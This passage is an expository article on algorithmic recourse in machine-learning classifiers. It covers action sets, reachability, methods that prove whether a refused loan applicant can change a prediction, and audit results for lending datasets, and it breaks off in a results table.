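# Algorithmic recourse in machine learning: feasibility, reachability and what recourse guarantees

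## What recourse is and what a claim of recourse says

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change what a machine-learning system decides about them or shows them by changing something they control. Researchers study it mostly in lending, hiring and public benefits, where an automatic refusal can leave someone without a home or a job. They also study it in recommender systems, which pick the films, videos or articles a user sees.

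The usual example is a refused loan. The lender uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, here "approve" and "refuse", based on features of each applicant such as income, age, number of credit cards, and whether the applicant has ever defaulted. Developers fit the classifier to records of past borrowers to find the rule that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. They usually don't account for which features an applicant could change. Income can rise or fall, but age can only increase, and a feature that records whether someone has ever defaulted can't go from "yes" back to "no".

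### From explanations to actions

Much of the current work on recourse goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter and her colleagues wanted to explain automated decisions without publishing how the model works. They proposed the counterfactual explanation, which states how an input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. In their example, a lender turned down an applicant because her income was £30,000, and would have offered her the loan if it had been £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time, which is the aim that recourse grew out of.

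To find a counterfactual explanation, Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that is close to the person's real input x and gets roughly the target output y′. They minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raise the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features.

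The formula contains no information about what a person can do. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For two of the five students they list, both Black, the changes needed to get an average predicted grade were a higher exam score and being white. These counterfactuals are informative as explanations because they expose the model's dependence on race, but nobody could act on them.

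In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) define recourse as a person's ability to get a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing features that the person can alter. They also argue that transparency is no substitute for recourse, because a lender can publish every weight in a simple model and some applicants may still have no way to get approved.

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, took the word "reachability" from formal verification and the study of dynamical systems. Engineers in those fields ask which states a system can get into from its present one, for instance whether a signalling system could ever let two trains onto the same stretch of track. Dean and colleagues asked which items a user of a recommender system could ever bring up by changing their ratings. The same question applies to a loan applicant,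 whose reachable set is the set of all inputs they can get to from their current one.

### The cheapest action, and any action at all

Let x be an applicant's features, and let f(x) = 1 mean approval. An action a is a list of changes, one for each feature, so that the applicant's features afterwards are x + a. The action set A(x) holds every action that the analyst assumes the applicant is able to take. A cost function gives each action a number for how hard, or how unlikely, it is. The minimum-cost recourse problem is then:

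minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to f(x + a) = 1.

Ustun and colleagues solve this problem for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total passes a threshold. They use integer programming, a family of methods that either finds the best solution to a problem with discrete choices or proves that no solution exists. They solve the problem repeatedly, each time excluding the combinations of features already found, to build a list called a flipset. Their hypothetical example includes a reduction from five credit cards to three and a reduction in debt from $3,250 to $1,000. A lender could print such a list on a refusal letter.

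A weaker question, which ignores cost, is whether any action a in A(x) gives f(x + a) = 1. If one does, approval is feasible for this applicant, however difficult or unusual the action. If none does, the applicant has a fixed prediction, one that is the same at every point of the reachable set. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls finding a good action for somebody recourse *provision*, and determining whether any action would lead to approval recourse *verification*. Verification can detect the harm the paper calls *preclusion*, in which a fixed refusal shuts a person out of credit or work.

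An answer to the feasibility question is an existence claim about one model, for one starting point, under one action set. The analyst chooses the action set, and that choice can change the answer. If a linear classifier gives some weight to income and the action set puts no ceiling on income, every applicant has recourse, because a large enough income will outweigh anything else. With ceilings, some applicants may have no recourse. Suppose a model has ten yes-or-no features that applicants can change, each worth one point, and one feature they cannot change, worth minus 1.5 points, and approval takes ten points. An applicant with the unchangeable feature can score at most 8.5 and so has no recourse.

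Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, so that an audit does not declare recourse impossible only because the auditor set the limits too tightly. They accept that a model may then pass the audit even when recourse requires an absurd change, such as a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million, and they rely on the cost figures to expose such cases.

If no action works under a generous action set, none works under a narrower one, so a finding of no recourse holds even for people whose circumstances the auditor knows nothing about. A finding that recourse exists may not hold for a particular person, because the action it relies on may not be open to them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, point out that Ustun and colleagues treat opening a savings or retirement account as something an applicant can do, which may be false of an undocumented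 immigrant. They add that two changes can each be possible but not possible together. For example, a person who could either study for a master's degree or work overtime to pay down debt may be unable to do both. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that use only constraints true of everyone, including those that model how one feature causes another. Kothari and colleagues conclude that an audit built on such universal constraints should be used to flag a harmful model, not to certify a safe one.

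The cost of recourse gives some of the information that a claim of existence leaves out. For audits, Ustun and colleagues measure cost as the largest percentile shift that an action requires in any feature, so a minimum cost of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. They applied this measure to credit-card records of 30,000 people while varying a routine training setting that controls how many features a model keeps. Test error barely changed, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, and at the stricter settings some people lost recourse entirely. They traced the loss to one feature, which marks whether a person has ever defaulted, and proposed recording only recent defaults instead.

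In a second experiment, they trained one model on a full set of borrowers and another on the same set without borrowers under 35. For young adults, the median cost was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. These costs are calculated as if a percentile were equally hard to gain in every feature, unless an expert sets the weights by hand. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) argues that no single cost function fits everybody and that costs should also reflect how long an action takes.

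### A model that shuts out 42 people

Kothari and colleagues give a small, fully specified example. A lender has records of 150 people with two features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or over. Each feature is 0 for no and 1 for yes, and can only change from 0 to 1, because a past application can't be undone and people don't get younger.

| Applied before | 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate model | Errors | Points a person can reach |
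|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 | approve | 10 | all four |
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 25 | approve | 11 | (0,1) and (1,1) |
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 25 | approve | 12 | (1,0) and (1,1) |
| 1 | 1 | 27 | 15 | refuse | 15 | (1,1) only |

With so few features, the most accurate model predicts the majority outcome in each row. It approves the first three groups and refuses the fourth, making 48 errors. The fourth group has 42 people, 15 of whom would have repaid. They are all at (1,1), where both features are already at their limit, so their reachable set contains only that point, which the model refuses.

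A better search for actions cannot help these 42 people, because no action open to them would get them approved. As long as the lender uses these two features, the only way to give them recourse is to approve them all. That removes 15 errors and adds 27, so the total rises from 48 to 60 and the error rate from 32% to 40%. A lender who looks only at accuracy would choose the first model and have no reason to notice that it leaves this group without recourse. The model is also very transparent, since its only rule is to refuse people who are both over the age line and applying again. The lender could instead change the features, much as Ustun and colleagues suggest for old defaults. If the first column recorded only applications made in the past year, the 42 could get approved by waiting until their earlier applications no longer counted.

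### Why recourse might matter

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the fullest argument for valuing recourse, based on its role in planning. Somebody might want a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. Refusing the loan blocks every later step, and people who cannot trust that they will find a way round such refusals have little reason to make long-term plans. The danger is greatest for those with nothing to fall back on. In a New Jersey study that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite, 42% of people whose driving licences the state had suspended reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those who lost their jobs reported being unable to find another.

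They describe recourse as a *modally robust* good, a term from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Such a good provides a benefit now and would still provide it if circumstances were different. A friend, for example, is on your side now and would still be if you fell on hard times. People have recourse in this sense when they can get unfavourable decisions reversed across a wide range of circumstances, and know that they can. They also defend recourse on Kantian grounds. On this view, dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, and both depend on being able to plan. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets this account beside one from Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, who argue that recourse matters because it gives people real options for getting things they value, such as work or education.

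Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument makes feasibility necessary for the good they describe, but far from sufficient. An applicant with no feasible action certainly lacks that good, but an applicant who has one may lack it too. A solver can prove that the action exists even if the applicant never hears of it, and the proof covers only the model as it stands that day.

They also consider the objection that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes a single refusal so damaging, and that it burdens the people with the least time and money. They reply that societies can work on both problems, and that recourse already exists but is badly distributed, since the wealthy hire lawyers and the well connected call in favours. I think this answers the objection about distraction better than the one about burden, because even if recourse were distributed fairly, the person the system turned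 down would still have to do the work. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) are more sceptical in *Explanation Hacking*, arguing that the drive for actionable explanations creates ethical problems of its own and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that recourse begins only after somebody has fixed the target, such as credit or admission, and so ignores how that target came to seem worth pursuing. This objection is weaker for a car loan than for a choice of career.

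### What a feasibility claim leaves open

Even if an audit finds that every applicant a lender refuses has at least one feasible action, it is still unclear whether anyone is likely to take it. Dean and colleagues distinguish feasibility, which concerns what is possible, from cost, which brings in a model of likelihood. An applicant who would have to move a feature by 66 percentiles formally has recourse, and so does one who never learns which feature to move.

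The claim also does not bind the lender. The proof assumes that the model f stays fixed, but real lenders retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend counterfactuals as a guide to future behaviour where the model changes little or where the lender freezes it for that applicant, and suggest that lenders could promise the outcome by contract. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who spends a year retaking courses to meet a university department's grade cutoff and returns to find that the cutoff has gone up.

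An approval may not help the applicant, even if the lender honours it. The classifier predicts repayment from features, and an action can change the prediction without changing the applicant's ability to repay. Ustun and colleagues warn that a flipset could then lead someone to take a loan on which they will default.

Recourse does not guarantee fairness either. Huang and Grote contrast recourse, which concerns a future decision, with contestability, which gives a person grounds to demand that an institution revoke a past one. The features that matter most for contesting a decision, such as race and age, are mostly ones people cannot change at will, so an action set leaves them out. A model could give every applicant a feasible action and still require some to do more because of their race.

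Recourse is undesirable in some systems. Kothari and colleagues say that content-moderation models should assign fixed predictions, so that malicious users cannot evade them by changing a few features. The feasibility problem has the same form for a spammer as for a borrower, and a proof that an action exists does not show whether anyone should be able to take it.

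## Proving that one person can or cannot change a prediction

To prove whether an applicant has recourse, an auditor must first write the action set as precise rules for how the applicant's features can change. An action is permitted only if it obeys every rule.

### The rules in an action set

Kothari and colleagues state each rule in ordinary language and as a formula a solver can use. The table adapts their examples, where x is a feature's current value and a is the change to it.

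| Kind of rule | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | The number of dependants stays the same | a = 0 |
| One-directional | "Has applied before" can go from no to yes but not back | a ≥ 0 |
| Integer | The number of accounts is a whole number from 0 to 10 | x + a is one of 0, 1, …, 10 |
| Encoding | Exactly one of "married" and "single" is 1 | (x₁ + a₁) + (x₂ + a₂) = 1 |
| Logical | A person without a job works zero hours a week | new hours ≤ 168 × new value of "employed" |
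| Causal | Extra years at an address add at least as many years to age | a for years at address ≤ a for age |

Immutable, one-directional and integer rules apply to one feature at a time. Encoding, logical and causal rules tie features together, so a program that checks each feature separately cannot enforce them. Many of these joint rules come from the way a dataset stores information. It may record monthly income as three yes-or-no features: "at least 3,000", "at least 5,000" and "at least 10,000". Somebody who earns 10,000 must have a yes in all three, and a program that switches on only the last one has described a person who cannot exist. (Kothari and colleagues print the logical rule with its two features swapped, which would let an unemployed person work 40 hours a week. The table gives the version that fits their description.)

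Under causal rules, a feature can change even though nobody can act on it directly. Applicants cannot choose to be older, but if they stay at the same address for two more years, they will also be two years older, and both changes may affect the model's prediction.

Some rules reflect what a lender may reasonably ask rather than what is possible. Kothari and colleagues hold the number of dependants fixed. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group, includes an example in which it can rise. Both choices are defensible, since people do have children but no lender should suggest having a child as a way to get a loan. Under the stricter rule, "no recourse" means that the applicant has no way to get the loan while the number of dependants stays the same.

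Action sets describe changes in features, but one thing a person does can change several features at once. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine a lender that looks at income and time in the current job. An applicant told only to earn more might move to a better-paid job, with no reason to suspect that the move could hurt her. Her income goes up, but her time in the job drops to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise, both features would have gone up, and a smaller raise than the advice mentioned might have been enough. An action set can include both moves, but only if the auditor knows that people raise their incomes in these ways.

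Many methods still use much simpler rules. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding recourse that stays valid when the model changes, lets users fix features or limit them to a range. These limits can express one-directional changes, such as education that can only rise, but not rules that link two features.

### Rules for everyone and rules for one person

Kothari and colleagues call constraints that hold for every applicant "inherent" constraints. An auditor can take these from the document that defines the features. Physical limits and encoding rules are the clearest cases. Personal constraints come from one applicant's circumstances, such as an illness that rules out longer working hours.

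*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* divides personal constraints into hard and soft ones. Hard constraints remove a feature from a person's options, which alters the reachable set. Soft constraints make some changes less welcome than others, which alters only how heavily changes within that set are penalized. The paper measures both effects on partly synthetic loan data, where applicants can generally change their income, savings, loan duration and loan amount. Its reference solver uses the exact equations that link the features to search a grid of possible actions.

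When every simulated applicant could change all four features, the solver found recourse for 95.9% of them. The figure fell to 79.6% when each could change only three, chosen at random, then to 53.9% with two and 22% with one. These figures are partly due to the set-up, which required the solver to avoid unusual combinations of features. Without that requirement, it found recourse more often, but its success rate still declined in a similar way.

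Soft constraints left the success rate at 95.9%, as expected if they affect only cost, but they changed the advice. When the solver didn't use applicants' rankings, 61% of applicants were advised to make at least one of the changes they least wanted. Using the rankings lowered that share to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the cost rose. If some of those applicants had ranked a feature last because they could not change it at all, the advice would have been useless to them. A form that only asks people to rank their options would therefore make recourse look more common than it is.

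Estimates of how hard a change is cannot fill this gap if they come from the training data alone. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders who scale their features by how much each one varies among past applicants. One lender might treat a year in a job as equal to $5,000 of income and the other as equal to $10,000, so they could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither figure measures how hard the change would be for that person. An applicant who could get a raise only through six months of gruelling work might do better to wait six months, if longer employment would also get the loan approved.

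To give advice that fits, a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox because the advice is supposed to give people more control over their lives, but to make it useful, the lender would have to intrude on their privacy, which is part of their autonomy. The researchers acknowledge that people give private information to lawyers without losing autonomy, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders do not.

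*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* proposes a lighter approach. Before recommending anything, the lender asks applicants which features they can change and how hard each change would be. The paper assumes that applicants will answer truthfully, since lying would only get them worse advice. It acknowledges that this reasoning would fail if people with fewer options also received extra help. An audit, however, usually takes place before there are any applicants to ask.

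### Why a proof of "no recourse" holds for more people

Let A be the set of actions that the universal rules allow, and R the set of points an applicant can reach with those actions. Adding the applicant's personal rules can only remove actions, so the personal action set A′ lies inside A, and the personal reachable set R′ lies inside R. If the model refuses every point in R, it also refuses every point in R′. If it approves some point in R, the personal rules may have removed that point.

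A "no" therefore holds for every applicant with the same starting features, but a "yes" may not, so Kothari and colleagues use their audits only to flag harm. Omitting a universal rule makes the reachable set R too large, so some "yes" answers will also be wrong, but every "no" will still be right.

The argument depends on the universal rules being true of everyone, and some of the rules Kothari and colleagues use are open to dispute. For the German credit data, their action set holds the loan amount and duration fixed. Real applicants can ask for a smaller loan, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* treats both features as changeable in its simulation of the same dataset. Under the stricter action set, a finding of no recourse means that the applicant cannot get a loan of that amount and duration. For the home equity loan data, they also hold an external risk score fixed,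 although such scores normally improve when people pay down their debts. Some of the people they count as having no recourse might be approved once their score improved.

The argument also holds only if the new rules are added to the old ones rather than replacing them. For example, if "age cannot change" is replaced with "age rises with years at the same address", neither rule's action set contains the other's. A method that holds age fixed can therefore miss a way to change the prediction that involves waiting.

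When the people involved in an audit disagree about the rules for what a person can change, Kothari and colleagues suggest keeping only the rules that everybody accepts. If a prediction cannot be changed under these consensus rules, it cannot be changed under any one person's rules either. Cheon and colleagues instead run the test separately under each rival action set and look for predictions that stay fixed under all of them. This can detect cases that the consensus rules miss. Suppose an applicant must change two features to be approved, and one expert thinks the first feature is immutable while another thinks the second is. The applicant cannot be approved under either expert's action set, but the consensus rules contain neither restriction, so under them the applicant can change both features and be approved.

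Cheon and colleagues also loosen one rule at a time to find out which one keeps a prediction fixed. They trained models on the records of 29,400 defendants in New York State to predict who would be rearrested within three years. Their action set let defendants clear their criminal history and take part in more programmes, but did not let them change demographic or sentencing features. Using random samples from the reachable set, they found 5,084 people with fixed predictions. Most of these predictions could change once the researchers let age at release or a marker for drug abuse vary, which shows that the model relied on those features more than on criminal history. No defendant can choose their age at release, so the remedy is to change the model, for instance by dropping the feature.

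A proof that someone can change a prediction leaves some gaps, even when the list of personal rules is complete. The auditor has to decide what counts as approval, and Barocas and colleagues note that lenders also set an interest rate. A borrower who would accept only a low interest rate learns little from a proof that she could get a loan at a high one. The proof also concerns only one set of feature values, which people may fail to reach exactly. A model might approve applicants with two to four years in their job and refuse those with five or more, so someone who takes too long over the other changes would leave the approved range before finishing them.

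In content moderation, where the harm is that spammers can evade the model, a proof that they can is more reliable than a proof that they cannot. The action set lists the manipulations that the auditor thinks a spammer can carry out. If real spammers can carry out others, their reachable set is larger, so a proof that they can evade the model still holds, but a proof that they cannot may fail.

### Building the reachable set

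In Kothari and colleagues' scheme, a verification method returns "yes" if it finds a permitted action that leads to approval, returns "no" if it proves that every permitted action leads to refusal, and abstains otherwise. A search that stops after an hour without finding an action that leads to approval has to abstain, because it has not proved that none exists.

Their own method lists every point the applicant can reach before it consults the model. To build the list, it solves an integer program that finds the smallest permitted nonzero change. It adds the resulting point to the list, adds a constraint that excludes this change, and solves the program again. The list is complete when the program has no solution left.

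In the example of the lender with two yes-or-no features (whether somebody has applied before and whether they are 60 or over), the list for an applicant at (0,0) starts with only that point. The program adds the two single changes, (1,0) and (0,1), then the double change, (1,1), and finds nothing on its fourth attempt. For an applicant at (1,1), the first attempt finds nothing, so the list contains only (1,1). The auditor then gets the model's prediction at each point on the list. A single approval shows that the applicant can change a refusal, while refusals at every point prove that they cannot, provided the list is complete.

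Reachable sets grow very quickly with the number of features. Twenty features that can each switch from no to yes independently give more than a million points. Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups so that no rule connects features in different groups, list the possible changes within each group, and combine the lists. If three groups have four, five and six reachable settings, the method solves 15 small programs instead of the 120 larger ones a direct search would need. Proving that the person cannot change the prediction still requires querying the model at all 120 combinations.

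The reachable sets do not depend on the model, so a lender can build them once and use them to test every model it is considering. Applicants who differ only in immutable features can share a set. A partial list of reachable points can prove that a person can change the prediction, but not that they cannot, so the auditor can start with one for each person and complete it only for those who have no approval on it. The method uses only the model's predictions, so it works for a neural network as well as for a linear score.

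A proof that works by listing every possible feature value requires discrete features, because nobody can list all the values of a continuous one. Kothari and colleagues divide continuous features into bands before training their models. They leave tests based on random samples to later work.

They chose this approach partly because they thought it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to build complex models such as neural networks or ensembles, which combine many smaller models, into the search. This now looks too pessimistic for ensembles of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by comparing features with thresholds, so it treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) use this to replace each continuous feature with a choice among intervals, without losing any accuracy. They then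 require that the applicant's new features lead to exactly one end point, or leaf, in each tree, and that the scores of these leaves add up to the desired prediction.

Khouna and colleagues tested several kinds of exact solver on ten datasets with 5 to 57 features. Constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of any solution, did best overall. The solvers look for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, but if one proves that no change can satisfy the constraints, it has also proved that the applicant has no recourse. An auditor who wanted such a proof would have to switch off the optional requirement that the new features look typical of the data, because an unusual combination may still be reachable. The auditor would also have to solve the problem again for every model, whereas Kothari and colleagues can reuse their lists.

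### Certifying recourse from an error rate

Querying the model at every reachable point can take a long time if each prediction is slow. Kothari and colleagues prove a theorem that sometimes makes this unnecessary. It uses the false negative rate, which is the share of people who did repay that the model would have refused. Take a dataset with n⁺ people who repaid, and let R be any set of points that the applicant can reach. The model must give the applicant recourse if

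false negative rate < (number of people in the dataset who repaid and whose features lie in R) / n⁺.

Multiplying both sides of the condition by n⁺ shows that the model wrongly refuses fewer people than there are repayers in R, so it must approve at least one of those repayers. The applicant can reach that person's features and would then get the same approval.

In the two-feature example, 90 people repaid, 15 of them at (1,1). An applicant at (1,1) can reach only that point, so the bound is 15/90, or 16.7%. The most accurate model refuses everybody at (1,1) and nobody else. It therefore wrongly refuses the 15 who repaid, and its false negative rate equals the bound. The theorem requires a rate strictly below the bound, so it correctly gives no guarantee of recourse for applicants at (1,1), who have none.

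If a different model refused only first-time applicants aged 60 or over, who are at (0,1), it would wrongly refuse the 25 of them who repaid. Applicants at (0,1) can reach (0,1) and (1,1), where 40 people repaid in total. Since 25 is less than 40, the theorem guarantees them recourse, and they would indeed be approved if they applied a second time.

When the condition fails, the applicant may still have recourse. A model that approved only people at (1,1) would wrongly refuse 75 of the 90 repayers, more than the 40 that the theorem allows for somebody at (0,1), but this person could still get approved by applying again. The theorem can therefore prove that a person has recourse, but not that they lack it. Personal constraints can also overturn its finding of recourse, as they can any other finding of recourse. The theorem also needs data dense enough for the reachable set to contain people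 who repaid, and such data is harder to find as the number of features grows.

### Impossible advice and missed recourse

Most recourse software is designed to recommend actions, not to prove that none exists. Kothari and colleagues describe two ways it fails when auditors use it for verification. A *loophole* occurs when the software recommends an action that is impossible to take because it breaks a rule in the action set. A *blindspot* occurs when the software finds no action for someone who has recourse.

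Loopholes arise when a search cannot enforce all the rules. Gradient descent, for example, improves a solution in small continuous steps, so it cannot enforce a rule that a feature must be a whole number. Blindspots arise when the search is incomplete, for instance because it considers only the features of people already in the data, or generates many candidates and discards those that break the rules.

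Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) use a careful version of the generate-and-discard approach in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*. They learn the typical profiles of approved applicants and favour those close to the person seeking recourse. The distribution from which they draw candidates already accounts for features that cannot change or can change in only one direction. They then discard any candidate that the classifier rejects or that breaks a causal rule. They found recourse for everyone they tested within a fixed number of draws. If they had discarded every candidate for an applicant, they could not have told whether that person had no recourse or the draws had missed it.

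To measure how common these failures are, Kothari and colleagues built complete reachable sets for three lending datasets: 5,842 people from the home equity dataset HELOC, 1,000 from the German credit data, and 120,268 from Give Me Some Credit. They trained three models on each dataset: logistic regression, a linear classifier, and two ensembles of decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest. They then compared the true answers with those of two existing methods. One was the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues, and the other was DiCE, a program by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan that produces a varied set of counterfactuals for any model. Both methods can enforce rules about single features but not rules that link several features. The table gives the results for DiCE as percentages of the people each model refuses.

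| Dataset | Model | No recourse exists | DiCE gives impossible advice | DiCE misses recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Logistic regression | 22.2% | 34.4% | 21.0% |
| HELOC | XGBoost | 22.3% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German credit | Logistic regression | 7.4% | 16.6% | 0.9% |
| German credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German credit | Random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% |
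| Give Me Some Credit | Logistic regression | 15.6% | 34.6% | 4.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |

For the XGBoost model on HELOC, 77.7% of refused applicants had recourse. DiCE produced advice for 57.3%, but the advice was impossible for 42.1%, which left 15.2% with advice they could follow. A reader would not always notice that the advice was impossible, because about 27% of people got advice to change five or more features at once.

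For the remaining 42.7% of people, DiCE reported only that it had found no counterfactuals and that other settings might help. About half of these people had recourse. Kothari and colleagues consider returning no advice the less harmful failure, since the user at least knows that something went wrong, though not whether the cause is the model, the search or a bug. An auditor can remove impossible advice by checking each recommendation against the full action set with one more integer program, but this doesn't help people whose recourse the search missed.

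Ustun and colleagues' method works only on the linear models. On HELOC, it missed nobody who had recourse, but it gave impossible advice to 41.1% of those refused. On the German data, it missed recourse for 1.3%, probably because it held age fixed and so overlooked options that involve waiting.

Kothari and colleagues also repeated the HELOC audit with fewer rules, to see how much preclusion a simpler action set would miss. When the rules only held immutable features fixed, required whole numbers and set upper and lower limits, the method of Ustun and colleagues found an action for 99.9% of the people whom the logistic regression refused. But for 95.5% of those refused, the suggested action was impossible. Adding rules that let some features change in only one direction lowered the share with an action to 85.9%. Under the full action set, 77.8% actually had one.

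In the paper's table, 22.2% of people had no recourse. One-directional rules revealed about 14 percentage points of this, and the joint rules revealed another 8. These figures do not support the paper's text, which attributes near-universal recourse to an action set that already includes one-directional rules and concludes that preclusion appears only under more complex constraints. An auditor limited to simple software would therefore find many of the people without recourse by specifying which way each feature can move, but would still miss more than a third of them.

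A lender can also use these results to choose between models. On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally good at ranking people who repaid above people who did not, but the share of refused applicants without recourse was 9 percentage points lower under XGBoost. The other two datasets showed more of a trade-off. On the German data, the random forest ranked applicants slightly better but left four times as large a share of those it refused without recourse. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse but ranked applicants noticeably worse. Each model refuses different people, so the percentages have different bases, and a lender should compare the number of people without recourse as well as the rate.

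More data will not necessarily correct a model that gives some applicants a refusal they cannot change. Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they approve the loan, so these applicants never get the chance to show that the refusal was a mistake.

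## Certifying recourse for whole groups and building it into training

Kothari and colleagues' audits give an exact answer for each person in a dataset, but a lender will also use the model on future applicants. A new applicant may have a combination of features that no past applicant had, and if the model refuses them, they may have no way to change the decision. The risk is greater when the dataset leaves out people the lender previously turned away.

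In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) audit a region of the feature space instead of a list of people. A region contains every combination of features that fits some description, such as all plausible loan applicants or all Black women who might apply. It is *responsive* if everyone in it has recourse and *confined* if everyone in it has a fixed prediction. Many regions are neither because they contain both kinds of people.

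A sample of people from a region can disprove that the region is responsive or confined, but cannot prove either. One person without recourse shows that the region is not responsive, and one person with recourse shows that it is not confined. Even if everyone in the sample has recourse, someone else in the region may not.

### Searching for the largest confined box

Lawless and colleagues' method, ReVer (short for Region Verification), searches a region for the largest box in which nobody has recourse. A box is the part of the region that lies between a lower and an upper limit on each feature, such as "aged 21 to 25, with at most two credit cards". To measure a box's size, ReVer divides its width in each feature by the region's width in that feature, then adds up the results.

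If the largest confined box fills the whole region, the region is confined. If ReVer proves that no confined box exists, the region is responsive, because even one person without recourse would form a tiny confined box. Otherwise, the region is mixed, and the box contains some of the people without recourse.

To show that a box is confined, ReVer has to prove that no person in it has a permitted action that leads to approval. With a linear classifier, the limits of the box, the rules for actions and the approval threshold are all linear inequalities, so ReVer has to prove that these inequalities have no common solution. It does this with Farkas' lemma, a result from 1902. Write the inequalities as Mz ≤ b, where z holds the unknowns. By the lemma, they have no solution exactly when there are weights y ≥ 0, one for each inequality, such that

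Mᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1.

If you multiply each inequality by its weight and add the results, the unknowns cancel and leave 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible. The weights are therefore a certificate that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $50,000, and applicants can raise their income by up to $10,000. For the box of people who earn up to $30,000, let s be a person's income after acting, in thousands of dollars. The limits on the box and the action give s ≤ 40. Approval requires s ≥ 50, which is the same as −s ≤ −50. Multiplying both inequalities by a weight of 0.1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ 4 − 5 = −1, which is impossible, so nobody in the box has recourse.

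ReVer has to find the box as well as the weights. If the box contains everyone who earns up to u, the first inequality becomes s ≤ u + 10. The two weights must be equal for s to cancel, so both can be written as y. The lemma requires y(u + 10 − 50) = −1, which gives y = 1/(40 − u). This is a valid weight only if u is below 40, so in whole thousands the largest confined box ends at 39. This is correct because someone who earns 40 can reach 50 and get approved.

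The search is a *mixed-integer quadratically constrained program* because the condition multiplies two unknowns, a weight and a limit of the box. Such programs are generally harder to solve than the integer programs that auditors use for one person, but the size of this one depends on the number of features and rules, not on the number of people in a dataset.

### Features that must be whole numbers

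Farkas' lemma applies only to unknowns that can take fractional values, whereas many features in lending data are yes-or-no. One solution is to find a separate certificate for every combination of discrete values, but the HELOC home equity data has 42 yes-or-no features and therefore more than four trillion combinations.

Lawless and colleagues prove that ReVer can often drop the whole-number requirement and still get the right answer. Their theorem allows three kinds of rule: a whole-number limit on one variable, a requirement that one variable not exceed another, and a cap on the total of a group of variables, such as allowing only one marital status per person. No variable may belong to two groups, and the "not exceed" rules may not link variables that belong to groups or form a cycle.

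Under these conditions, every corner of the set of permitted people and actions has whole-number coordinates. A linear score reaches its highest value at a corner, so if some fractional combination of person and action leads to approval, a whole-number combination does too.

Under other rules, ReVer could find recourse that does not exist if it ignored the whole-number requirement. Suppose that switching a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 lowers a second feature by 10, that the second feature cannot go below 0, and that the model approves anyone whose first feature is at least 0.5. Without the whole-number requirement, a person with values of 0 and 7 could get approved by switching halfway, which would lower the second feature to 2. But nobody can switch halfway, and a full switch is not allowed because it would lower the second feature to −3, so this person has no recourse.

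Two of the HELOC rules have this form, linking the time since a borrower's last missed payment to the length of the account history, in steps of three and five years. ReVer handles them by fixing the two yes-or-no features involved at each of their possible values, which requires only four certificates. When a model has too many such rules, an auditor can ignore the whole-number requirement throughout. This makes the action set too generous, so a finding of no recourse still holds and every box found to be confined is confined. But if ReVer finds no box, some people may still lack recourse.

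### What checks on a dataset miss

Lawless and colleagues compared ReVer with checks on individual people in three datasets: HELOC, the Give Me Some Credit loan data, and a set of Twitter accounts used for bot detection. They trained a logistic regression on half of each dataset. They then defined regions by fixing the features nobody can change, so one region might be all people of a given age with a given number of dependants. They kept the regions that contained at least five people from the training half.

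One comparison method checked everyone in the training data who fell within a region, and another checked 100 random points from the region. The table gives percentages of regions.

| | HELOC | Give Me Some Credit | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 155 | 715 | 20 |
| Responsive, according to ReVer | 54.2% | 60.1% | 25.0% |
| Confined, according to ReVer | 0.0% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
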